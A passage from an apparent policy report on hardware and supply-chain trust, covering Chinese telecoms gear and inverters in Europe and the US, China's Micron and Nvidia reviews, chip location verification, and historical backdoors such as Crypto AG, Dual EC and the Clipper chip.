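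The operators object mainly to the price. *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear will cost 3 times official* (Huang, 2026) reports that GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile industry's trade association, put the cost of removal at up to $46 billion, roughly three times what the Commission had suggested. The association has a reason to choose high assumptions because its members would have to pay, and the Commission has a reason to choose low ones. Drei, an Austrian operator with several thousand mobile sites, expects to spend several hundred million euros, according to Xinhua's *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines as certain EU countries move* (2026). Its competitor Magenta points out that Austria's regulator had approved the components. Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency and had an interest in finding such complaints, but the companies made them on the record.

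The original proposal would also have let the Commission designate whole countries as cyber security risks. Member states dropped that power around the end of November 2026 because they feared economic retaliation from Beijing, according to Politico reporting summarised in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (Kitson, 2026). Regulators would instead assess individual companies and could still ban or remove their equipment. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, objected that refusing to name adversaries could weaken the EU's influence.

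The change weakens the legal label more than the reasoning behind it, because security assessments would still consider risks from countries outside the EU. Huawei could therefore fail because of its home government's power, even though no official list mentioned China. The retreat also shows that a buyer may depend on China for export sales as well as equipment. A government that can replace its radios in three years may still fear losing those sales next month. Member states' interests also differ. Spain has decided to keep Huawei in its mobile networks, according to El Español's *Alemania allana el camino para expulsar a Huawei mientras que España decide* (2026).

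### Solar inverters

The argument about telecoms vendors applies to any connected machine that many people depend on. A solar inverter turns the direct current from panels or batteries into the alternating current that homes and power grids use. Many inverters connect to the internet so that their makers can monitor and update them. One failed inverter affects one building, but thousands stopping together could upset the balance between supply and demand that a grid must constantly maintain.

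In November 2024 some American homeowners found that their inverters, made by the Chinese company Deye, had stopped working. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* dates the shutdown to 15 November. Messages on the devices referred to exclusivity agreements, according to a statement by EG4 Electronics (2024), a competitor that used the shutdown to promise its own customers better treatment. Sol-Ark, an American brand, sells inverters containing Deye's hardware and software, but the shutdown did not affect them. The affected owners had apparently bought units that Deye did not intend for the American market.

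Deye gave a milder account to the German technology site heise online, which published it in *Photovoltaics*. The company said that only a few inverters, all in the United States, had displayed a pop-up message, and that it had not remotely controlled or affected any device. It also said its contracts barred distributors from selling units in the United States without the required safety certification. Both sides could be partly right if the inverters contained a check that stopped them from working in unauthorised places, because such a check needs no command from the maker at the time.

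The distinction would have made little difference to the owners. They had paid for the machines, and lost power from their panels because of a dispute over sales territories in Deye's contracts with its distributors. This was a lockout, as this report uses the term, only if Deye had told the owners in advance that the inverters might stop. The episode is evidence that inverters can stop in this way, but because no government is known to have ordered it, it is weak evidence of what Beijing would do with them.

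Three days before the reported shutdown, Lithuania's parliament voted to block Chinese companies' remote access to larger solar and wind plants and batteries. LRT's *Lithuania passes law to block Chinese access to solar and wind farm* (2024) reported that the vote was 79 to 1, with six abstentions, and that the energy ministry counted more than 1,000 solar and wind farms above the 100-kilowatt threshold. Under the law, manufacturers from countries that Lithuania's security strategy treats as threats may not change a plant's power settings or switch its devices on and off. According to the timetable in pv magazine (2024), the law has covered new plants since 1 May 2025 and existing ones since 1 May 2026.

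A plant's owner may still buy and install Chinese inverters. pv Europe's *Lithuania takes the lead on cybersecurity in solar* explains that the law stops the maker from updating, maintaining or reconfiguring them remotely unless a third party is involved. This costs far less than removal, because the owner keeps the inverters and pays only for someone else to manage the connection. The law's weakness is that its size threshold exempts home systems, although ten thousand homes with 10-kilowatt systems have as much capacity as a thousand 100-kilowatt plants.

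On 28 July 2026 the US FCC added foreign-made inverters with remote connections to its Covered List, which prevents new models from getting the authorisation they need for sale. *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters* (Casper, 2026) reports that three weeks later the agency narrowed the rule to inverters that work in parallel with the grid. The security finding behind the rule concerned disruption and surveillance of the national grid, to which standalone inverters pose little threat. The FCC also made the rule stricter for grid-connected models by covering wired as well as wireless connections.

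Inverter models that already had authorisation may stay on sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026). The American rule therefore doesn't affect inverters already on roofs, while Lithuania's applies to existing plants. The American rule also covers "foreign-produced" devices from any country, including allies, and exempts inverters that qualify for an American manufacturing tax credit. Where an inverter is made is weak evidence of who controls its software, so the exemption makes the rule look partly like industrial policy. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) describes the wider change from listing particular high-risk suppliers to restricting whole categories of foreign products.

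### The Yutong bus test

Few of these decisions rest on a published test of the equipment. Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus, carried out such a test in the summer of 2025. It took two electric buses, a new one from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL, into an isolated space inside a mountain at Sandvika. Ruter wanted to know whether anyone could watch passengers through the cameras and whether a supplier could interfere with the bus.

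The cameras were not connected to the internet, so they could not transmit pictures from the bus. But the Yutong bus received software updates and sent diagnostic data over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card. That connection reached the system controlling the battery and power supply. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* concludes that the manufacturer could, in theory, stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive software updates remotely. Experts also found weaknesses in a Chinese update platform that Yutong and other companies use, and the platform's provider fixed them.

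The test showed what Yutong could access but found no evidence that the company had misused that access or intended to. Because the test compared a new bus with an older one, it could not separate the effect of Chinese manufacture from that of newer technology. *Ruter identifies cybersecurity risks in connected electric buses during tests*, published in the trade magazine Sustainable Bus, attributes the risk to remote updating rather than to the bus's origin, and notes that a new Mercedes coach can also receive updates this way. Origin still matters to a buyer who fears that a government could force a manufacturer to use its access, since the German and Chinese governments have different powers over their companies and different disputes with Norway.

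Yutong replied that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affect comfort, display and diagnostic functions, not the control of the vehicle. It also said, according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, that it stores European vehicle data in Frankfurt, but the storage location doesn't affect whether someone can stop a bus. Yutong may have accurately described how it normally handles updates, while Ruter described what the connection would permit. However, the company's claim that remote control was technically impossible is hard to reconcile with the access to the power system.

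Norwegian operators had about 850 Yutong buses, by EVMagz's count. Ruter began building firewalls to keep control of its buses local and did not propose scrapping them. Remote traffic to the Yutong bus's critical systems passes through a single connection, so engineers can easily cut it. They can also delay incoming signals and inspect updates before they reach the bus. Australia believed that no comparable barrier would protect a 5G network, where sensitive functions are spread across many sites and depend on one another.

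Ruter will also set stricter security requirements in future tenders and is working with national and local authorities on clear rules for the whole sector. None of the measures it announced excludes Chinese manufacturers. It wants the requirements in place soon because later buses, with more driver assistance and eventually some autonomy, will have more closely connected systems and be harder to isolate.

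## China's investigations of Micron and Nvidia chips

While Western governments were removing Chinese equipment from their networks, China's government began to investigate the American chips in its computers. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, opened a review of the memory-chip maker Micron in 2023. In 2025 it summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to answer questions about backdoors and remote shutdown. The regulator published no technical evidence against either company.

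### The Micron review

China has had a formal system for reviewing the security of technology products since April 2020. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) describes two ways a review can start. A company must request one if it holds personal information on more than a million users and wants to list its shares abroad. Officials can also start one if a ministry in the system thinks a product may affect national security and a central commission approves.

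Chinese officials began reviewing Micron on 31 March 2023. They cited national security and cybersecurity laws and said they wanted to protect critical infrastructure from "hidden product problems", according to WilmerHale's *China Launches Cybersecurity Review Against Micron* (2023). DigiChina (2023), a Stanford University project that translated the notice, observed that the notice revealed little. On 21 May the regulator announced that Micron had failed the review. The South China Morning Post noted that the regulator did not name the risks it had found or the products affected.

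The US Commerce Department said China's claims about Micron had "no basis in fact", according to Axios' *Chinese agency claims U.S. chipmaker Micron poses national security risk* (2023). Outsiders could not tell which government was right. Australia had not published tests of Huawei's equipment either, but it had given an argument that others could dispute.

The ban applied to operators of critical information infrastructure. China defines that category broadly, and it could include telecoms, transport and finance companies, according to Reuters' *China fails Micron's products in security review, bars some purchases*. According to TechNode's *China bars US chipmaker Micron from key infrastructure projects* (2023), other companies could legally keep buying from Micron, which had earned about 11 percent of its revenue in China the previous year.

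According to Geopolitechs, the ban significantly reduced Micron's Chinese revenue because companies it did not cover also became very cautious about dealing with Micron. In June 2023, Micron estimated that about half of its sales to companies based in mainland China and Hong Kong were at risk. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Micron's business supplying server chips to data centres in China had never recovered, and that the company planned to end it but keep selling to Chinese car and phone makers.

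Fear of a kill switch probably doesn't explain the ban, because memory chips store data for a processor and have no network connection of their own. Chinese officials had more reason to fear that the United States would order a halt to supplies. Such an order had nearly closed ZTE in 2018, and in December 2022 the United States restricted exports to YMTC, a Chinese memory maker that competes with Micron. Chinese buyers could also replace Micron fairly easily, since two large South Korean companies sell similar chips.

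### The H20 summons

Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are much harder to replace, because most AI developers write their software for them. Nvidia designed one model, the H20, for Chinese data centres so that it would comply with US export controls. The US government nevertheless blocked H20 sales in April 2025, then said in mid-July that it would let them resume. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia.

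Its notice, which Geopolitechs translated, said that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips. It also said that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely were "already mature". Nvidia had to explain the risks and submit supporting documents. The notice did not say that anyone had found such a feature in an H20, and Nvidia could have developed the technologies without building them into that chip.

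Nvidia answered the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. Like the Pentagon's denial about the F-35, Nvidia's did not cover the withdrawal of support. Nvidia's customers rely on software that the company keeps updating, and the US government could order it to stop the updates.

The summons was not a penalty, and the likely fines, of up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), would have been negligible for Nvidia. A formal review like Micron's could have cost the company much more by barring state agencies and state-owned companies from buying the H20.

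The government pressured buyers without a formal review. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that the authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told China's largest technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October, and its finance chief said large orders had never materialised.

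### The Chip Security Act

The American proposals that Beijing cited were real. In the spring of 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who had once designed computer chips, told Reuters about a two-part plan. Regulators would first require a way to check that exported chips were where their licences allowed. The second part, the only one that would disable chips, would require a way to stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

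The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced that May, required the tracking but not the start-up lock. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate version would have required exporters, within 180 days, to fit advanced chips with a way to verify their location and to report any chip that someone had moved or tampered with. Stronger "secondary" protections would have followed in stages. A press report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* said that this left open the possibility of remote kill switches. Chinese officials could therefore cite the text of an American bill when they raised the subject of kill switches, although the bill did not require them.

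Later drafts were milder. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allowed several methods of checking, including audits at the buyer's site and certification by an American company that still controlled the chips, neither of which requires changing the chip. By March 2026 the deadline had grown from 180 days to a year, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic audits would let a smuggler move chips before the inspectors arrived.

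The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that month as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's own representatives had privately said they could track chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nothing in writing supports his account, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about it.

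By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century, and the last senator whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. Foster has returned to the idea of a lock and plans a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a GPU to have a licence to operate, and someone would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect.

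### How response time reveals location

A chip indoors cannot rely on satellite positioning, and its owner could fake the signal. The more demanding option in the bill uses the speed of light instead. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result. The signature proves which chip responded, and the server measures how long the response took.

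Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond through empty space and about 200 through optical fibre. The signal has to go out and come back, so the distance to the chip is at most

distance = speed × response time ÷ 2.

Suppose a company is licensed to use a chip in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and the landmark is in Singapore. If the answer arrives after 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 × 2 ÷ 2 = 300 kilometres away, even if the owner has a connection faster than fibre. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, could not have answered in time, because a signal would need at least 25 milliseconds to get there and back through empty space, and 38 through fibre.

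An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but cannot make it seem closer without copying its secret key. A late answer proves little, because a busy network also causes delays. Each unexplained millisecond of delay adds 100 kilometres to a distance estimate based on fibre. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of these estimates at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That accuracy, equivalent to a timing error of a third of a millisecond, is easily enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish two data centres in the same city.

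A chip that only reports its location keeps working wherever it is. Disabling it would take another feature, such as a circuit that shuts the chip down on command or a licence that expires. But a smuggler can evade tracking alone by disconnecting the chip so that it stops reporting. The exporter learns that the chip is missing and may refuse to sell to that customer again, but the chip still works. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to require chips to stop working without a recent location check, which would turn the tracking system into a kill switch. Chinese officials therefore had some reason to discuss tracking and remote shutdown together.

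### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia began offering its own location checks in December 2025 as part of Fleet Intelligence, an optional program that helps customers monitor their GPUs. The program estimates location from network delay, as The Decoder explains. Nvidia again denied that its chips contained kill switches, backdoors or tracking hardware, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*.

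On 30 November 2026, as Congress was settling the defence bill, Nvidia said it would start requiring the software at "neoclouds" outside the United States, but gave no date. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

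Martin also spoke to Richard Rudometkin, the head of sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a base in Malaysia. Rudometkin complained that new US licensing rules were slowing down honest customers, but said his company would gladly adopt the software if that helped them get approval for GPUs. One seller's opinion is weak evidence about buyers in general, but it suggests that some will accept tracking if they cannot get the chips otherwise, at least as long as the tracking cannot disable the chips.

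### Why China acted

The Chinese government may have feared a shutdown, wanted to help its own chipmakers, or sought an advantage in trade talks with Washington. The same restriction can serve all three motives, but they lead to different expectations about whom the government would restrict and when it would relent.

If China's main concern were security, officials would be strictest with the users a shutdown would hurt most. They would treat AMD, an American company that sells similar chips under the same laws, much as they treated Nvidia. They would relent only when the risk fell, for instance after an inspection or a change in American law. If the government mainly wanted to help domestic chipmakers, it would compare foreign chips with local ones and allow those that local companies could not yet match. If it were using the restrictions to bargain, it would tighten and ease them as negotiations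 changed.

The timing of the summons could reflect either a bargaining tactic or a security concern. The regulator waited until sales were about to resume, more than two months after members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act. A negotiator might wait to gain leverage, but a security official would also have had little reason to act while no chips were arriving. American officials had meanwhile given Beijing another reason to be unenthusiastic about the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said publicly that the chip was not advanced and that selling it could help limit Huawei's growth in China.

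The Financial Times reported that before the September order about the RTX Pro 6000D, regulators asked Chinese chipmakers how their products compared with Nvidia's, and concluded that the Chinese chips matched the Nvidia models Washington allowed into China. Regulators did not need this comparison to assess the risk of a kill switch, so it is the best evidence that industrial policy affected the decision.

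In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. Chinese customs officials at first said the H200 could not enter the country, although Beijing should have accepted the offer quickly if it had restricted the H20 mainly to win better chips. In late January 2026, Beijing allowed three of the country's largest technology companies to buy the H200. A photo caption in the Washington Examiner, citing Reuters, described this as an attempt to balance China's need for AI against the development of its own industry.

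The danger of a shutdown had not obviously fallen, since the H200 came from the same company, under the same American laws, and the Chip Security Act was still before Congress. But the chip on offer was now better than anything Chinese companies could make in quantity. Security may still have influenced who could buy it, since a technology company can survive an interruption to its AI work more easily than a power grid can survive a blackout.

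State purchases fit both motives. Reuters reported in November 2025 that China had told new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips, and that those in early construction had to remove foreign ones. State-funded projects may be the most sensitive, but they are also the easiest customers for a government to steer to local suppliers. Sales in late 2026 are a poor test, because the US and Chinese governments were both restricting them. Nvidia has stopped selling the H200s it had licences for, according to Faisal, though it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter.

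On this evidence, support for domestic chipmakers best explains the pattern, and a real fear of American power motivates that support. A country that expects to lose its foreign supply of chips has a security reason to develop its own, even if no foreign chip contains a kill switch. Nvidia could therefore have proved that the H20 had no kill switch or backdoor and still lost most of the orders.

### Whether a built-in switch is a security flaw

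Nvidia denied to Beijing that its chips had kill switches, and it opposed such switches just as firmly in Washington. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that a kill switch in the hardware would be a vulnerability no matter who was meant to control it. Hackers would look for a way to use it, and a single successful attack could reach the GPUs in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. A flaw in a finished chip is also hard to remove, whereas software can be fixed with an update. Reber cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found serious faults.

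He also rejected the comparison with phones that their owners can find or erase remotely, because those features are optional and the user controls them. A chip with a kill switch would be more like a car whose dealer kept a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia had a financial interest in opposing kill switches, which would have made its chips harder to sell abroad, but that does not make the technical argument wrong. Its distinction between optional features and kill switches has become harder to apply since it decided to make its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for some customers, although it has not said that the software can stop a chip.

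Supporters of "governable" chips, which would enforce some rules themselves, think they can be made secure. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers argued that such chips need neither secret monitoring nor insecure backdoors. They proposed operating licences for AI chips in data centres. The maker or a regulator would sign a licence valid for a limited period, and the chip would check the signature before working at full capacity. Without a renewal, the chip would slow down or stop.

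This design addresses part of Reber's objection, because the buyer would know about the licence and the chip would not have to accept outside commands. A thief who stole the signing key could issue licences for smuggled chips, but could not cancel a licence already loaded on an honest customer's chip. To disable that chip, the thief would have to block renewals, and a licence lasting several months would give engineers time to restore the service. Limiting the scheme to data centres would also leave the scanners and radar systems unaffected.

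A fault in the part of the chip that checks licences could still stop thousands of processors at once. Supporters can reply that Nvidia's chips already run complex internal software with the same kind of weakness, but that is a poor reason to add more. Good engineering also would not reassure a buyer who fears the licensing authority itself. A Chinese company with an operating licence would know exactly when its chips could stop, but it would still need Washington's consent to keep them running after that date.

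## Crypto AG, Dual EC and the discovery of secret access

For decades, Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, assured governments that its products were secure while the CIA owned the company and read those governments' messages. Nvidia may well have told Chinese officials the truth when it said its chips had no backdoors, but a company whose products did have them would have said the same thing.

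Crypto AG's owners wanted to spy on its customers, so they needed the machines to keep working. The history still matters to buyers who fear a kill switch, because they also have to decide how far to trust a supplier's claims that they cannot easily check.

### A cipher company with secret owners

A cipher machine scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. More than 120 countries used Crypto AG's machines, according to *The intelligence coup of the century*, a Washington Post investigation (Miller, 2020). The company's founder, Boris Hagelin, was an old friend of the American codebreaker William Friedman. In 1951 the two men reached what the National Security Archive (2020), a research institute in Washington, calls a "gentlemen's understanding". Under it, Hagelin would sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved.

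In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought Crypto AG in equal shares for about $5.75 million. A Liechtenstein law firm concealed their ownership using bearer shares, which don't name the owner, and only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's role.

The electronic machines combined each message with a long stream of characters that looked random. Peter Jenks, an analyst at the US National Security Agency (NSA), realised that a carefully designed circuit could produce a stream that seemed endless but repeated itself soon enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. Breaking a message could then take seconds instead of months. According to the BND's internal history, the weaknesses had to escape detection by the usual statistical tests and look like mistakes if anyone found them. Friendly governments received secure versions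 of the machines.

By 1980 the NSA could read 96 percent of the traffic it intercepted from the electronic machines that it and the Germans had influenced, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, which draws on leaked CIA and BND papers. The NSA could read about 7 percent of the traffic from new machines made by Gretag, a Swiss rival outside the agencies' control.

### Why the customers stayed

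Crypto AG's own engineers were among the first to suspect that something was wrong with its machines. In 1977 the NSA complained that it could suddenly no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages. Peter Frutiger, who led research and development, had apparently strengthened the Syrian machines without permission, and the chief executive fired him. Two other engineers later concluded that they could break one model by comparing just 100 characters of enciphered text with the original.

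Argentina became suspicious of Crypto AG's machines after losing the Falklands War to Britain in 1982. The company sent Kjell-Ove Widman, a mathematician who secretly worked with its owners, to Buenos Aires. He said that the NSA had probably broken an outdated voice scrambler, but that the company's main cipher machine was unbreakable. The scrambler really was insecure, which made his story plausible, and Argentina kept buying.

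The owners also cut prices, bribed officials and spread damaging stories about Gretag. Egypt switched from Crypto AG to Mils Electronic, an Austrian company that Western intelligence also controlled, though Crypto Museum is unsure how much that control affected the company's machines. Iraq stopped importing most cipher equipment because Saddam Hussein insisted on making it at home. The Soviet Union and China had never bought from Crypto AG.

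In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman who did not know the company's machines were rigged. Miller presents the arrest as Iran's late response to suspicions dating from 1986, when President Reagan's remarks about a bombing in Berlin revealed that the United States had read Libyan messages. Crypto Museum's *Hans Bühler* reports instead that Iran accused him of spying, bribery and illegal use of alcohol but never mentioned rigged machines, and that the CIA later concluded Iran had wanted someone to trade for an Iranian held in Switzerland. Iran's later conduct fits the second account better. It freed Bühler after nine months for $1 million, which the BND secretly supplied, and resumed buying Crypto AG equipment almost immediately.

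Bühler came home convinced that something was wrong with the machines and told journalists so. In March 1994 Crypto AG's chief executive, Michael Grupe, denied everything on Swiss television, arguing that the German and Swiss governments bought from the company and would never buy rigged equipment. Both governments were customers, but they received the secure versions. The CIA's historian thought Grupe's performance might have saved the operation.

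In December 1995, the Baltimore Sun described the NSA's role. Crypto AG called the story "pure invention" and "old hearsay" and said such tales went back 25 years or more, according to *Balto Sun Followup* (Wayner, 1995). At least six countries cancelled or suspended contracts during these years, including Argentina, Italy and Saudi Arabia.

Other customers may have kept buying because everyone else did. Andreas Linde, a Swedish entrepreneur who bought the company's international business in 2018, had dismissed the allegations as "just rumors". The Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a syndicated copy of Miller's article, reports that he did so because he assumed the foreign governments still buying the machines had tested them thoroughly. If each of those governments assumed the same about the others, their continued purchases were not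 evidence that the machines were secure.

Lost trust was only part of the reason Crypto AG declined. Its first year without a profit was 1987, during what Crypto Museum describes as a worldwide recession and five years before Bühler's arrest. Many governments were starting to build their own cipher equipment, and encryption later moved from special machines to ordinary software. By the mid-1990s the company survived only on American government money. The CIA kept it going because many customers never got around to replacing their machines. The agency sold the company's assets in 2018.

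### What the 2020 documents established

In February 2020 the Washington Post and two broadcasters, Germany's ZDF and Switzerland's SRF, published findings from the CIA's internal history of the operation and a BND oral history. The security researcher Bruce Schneier wrote that it was "not new news" (Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*). Much of the rigging had already been reported. Der Spiegel (1996) had quoted a former employee who said that he had to clear his designs with the BND's cipher office. The documents added proof, from the owners' own records, of who owned the company. American and German officials did not dispute that the documents were genuine.

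A Swiss parliamentary committee then investigated. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), which translates the committee's summary, says that Swiss foreign intelligence had known about the ownership since 1993 but had told almost nobody, not even the defence ministers of the time. Swiss police had looked into Bühler's claims in 1994 and dropped the case without finding out who owned the company. The committee found no evidence that the government had improperly influenced the police, but Crypto Museum reports that a Swiss intelligence official had assured the CIA he could make sure any investigation found no manipulation. A foreign customer would have been wrong to be reassured when the police dropped the case.

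Other countries also benefited from the weaknesses that the CIA and BND had paid for. With American consent, the Swiss service learned to read messages from the weakened machines itself. Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Sweden exchanged the weakened algorithms with Germany in a secret alliance called Maximator. Britain benefited during the Falklands War, though accounts differ on how. According to Crypto Museum, the NSA refused to help, and the Dutch navy gave the British what they needed to break Argentina's ciphers. According to the CIA's history, the Reagan administration passed intelligence to London.

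The committee found that the Swiss federal government had also bought insecure devices, from a second Swiss company. SRF identified the company as Omnisec, which Crypto Museum lists among the companies the agencies owned.

In July 2020, Linde's company, Crypto International, announced plans to lay off 83 of its 85 employees. The Swiss government had suspended the company's general export licence and then put off deciding on individual applications, so nobody can tell how many customers would have stayed after the disclosure.

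### Dual EC and its two constants

A supplier can also put a weakness into a public standard that any expert can read. Encryption depends on random numbers that outsiders cannot guess. Computers usually produce them with a generator, a procedure that turns a small secret starting value into a long series of such numbers. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approved a generator called Dual EC, which the NSA had promoted.

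Dual EC uses two published constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Points on such a curve can be added together, and multiplying a point by 3 means adding three copies of it. At each step, the generator uses a secret number, s, to calculate sQ, which produces its output, and sP, which produces its next secret number. Anyone may see the output because there is no known practical way to work out s from sQ.

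Now suppose that whoever chose the constants began with Q, picked a private number d, and set P = dQ. That person can take an output and multiply it by d:

d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP.

The result gives the generator's next secret number, and therefore all its later output. With ordinary numbers, anyone could find d by dividing P by Q, but on the curve this is as hard as finding s. The real standard drops 16 bits of each output, so the attacker has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do easily.

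Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, pointed this out at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They accused nobody because they could show only that someone might know d. The standard described how users could generate their own constants, but products seeking US government certification had to use the published ones. The warning discouraged many cryptographers from using Dual EC, which was also slow, but the algorithm stayed in the standard for years.

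In September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica used documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden to report on an NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption. The Times linked the programme to Dual EC, and NIST advised against using it. That December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA, an American security company, $10 million to make Dual EC the default generator in a widely used software toolkit. RSA denied that it had knowingly adopted a flawed generator, but it had kept Dual EC as the default for six years after the 2007 warning. NIST dropped Dual EC from its draft standard in 2014 and from the final version in 2015. Nobody has published d, so the case against the NSA is still an inference, though a strong one.

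### Juniper's altered constant

Juniper Networks, an American company, used Dual EC in firewalls that also encrypted traffic between offices. Juniper had replaced the standard's value for Q with its own, and it passed Dual EC's output through a second generator that should have hidden that output from eavesdroppers.

In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its software. A team led by the computer scientist Stephen Checkoway worked out that someone had swapped Juniper's Q for a different one in 2012, and that a programming error made the firewalls skip the second generator, which exposed Dual EC's raw output. Anyone who knew the secret relation between P and the new Q could decrypt the traffic of customers around the world.

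The intruders only had to replace one constant with another whose secret they knew, so they did not need to steal the NSA's secret, or Juniper's if it had one. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that they belonged to a group linked to the Chinese government. If so, a design the NSA had promoted helped a rival to spy on American equipment, which US government agencies also used.

A remote kill switch could fail in the same way. A machine that obeys shutdown commands signed by its maker must store a public key to check the signature. An intruder who can alter the maker's software updates could replace that key with their own and then sign shutdown commands without stealing the maker's private key.

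### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but openly give the government a way to listen. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each keep half of it, an arrangement known as key escrow. Investigators with legal authority would collect both halves. Every call also carried a short block of data that identified the chip and contained the encrypted key for that call.

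In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could defeat the system. The chip at the other end accepted any block with a correct 16-bit checksum, so a user could try fake blocks until one passed. The call would then have strong encryption that the government could not decrypt.

By then the plan was already unpopular, and 80 percent of Americans opposed it in a Time/CNN poll that year. Technology companies warned that foreign customers would not buy equipment whose keys the US government held. Few people outside the government bought Clipper devices, and the scheme had effectively ended by 1996.

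Clipper's designers offered more safeguards than Crypto AG's customers had, including divided keys and legal authorisation, but still failed to sell it. Potential buyers knew about the access before spending anything, and they could get encryption software free. Crypto AG's customers had only suspicions, and they had already bought machines and trained staff. The comparison is imperfect, because many people might have ignored Clipper even without the escrow. AT&T's Clipper device cost more than $1,000 and was useful only if the person at the other end had one too.

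### What the Snowden disclosures cost

In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, predicted that the loss of trust after the Snowden leaks would cost American cloud companies between $22 billion and $35 billion over three years. It assumed they would lose 10 or 20 percent of the foreign market to competitors. It supported this with a survey in which 10 percent of respondents outside the United States said they had cancelled a project with an American provider. James Staten, an analyst at the research company Forrester, thought the loss might reach $180 billion by 2016, partly because American customers might leave too.

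Sales did not collapse, and revenue at Amazon's cloud business rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. Revenue might otherwise have grown even faster, and the figures include American customers, so they do not rule out losses. But in 2015 Forrester put the lost spending on cloud services at only a little over $500 million for 2014 to 2016, noting that many customers had begun encrypting their data instead of changing provider. The think tank said that year that losses would probably far exceed $35 billion, but it gave examples of lost business rather than calculating a new total.

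Cisco, the American network equipment maker, saw a clearer drop in orders. In November 2013 it reported that they had fallen 18 percent in China, 25 percent in Brazil and 30 percent in Russia. One of its executives acknowledged that the disclosures were making Chinese customers hesitate, but the company also blamed weak economies across the developing world.

Several of the losses that can be traced to the disclosures were government contracts. Germany announced in 2014 that it would end a contract with the American telecoms company Verizon, citing concerns about surveillance. In December 2013 Brazil chose Saab's Gripen over a Boeing fighter in a deal worth about $4.5 billion, after learning that the NSA had spied on its president. A Brazilian official told Reuters that the spying had ruined Boeing's chances, though the Gripen was also cheaper and Saab had offered to share its technology.

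China had the most to gain from replacing American suppliers. Reuters found in 2015 that the Chinese central government's list of approved purchases had included 60 Cisco products in 2012 and none by late 2014. Over the same period, the list grew by about 2,000 products, nearly all of them Chinese.

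## Tractors, trains and the right to repair

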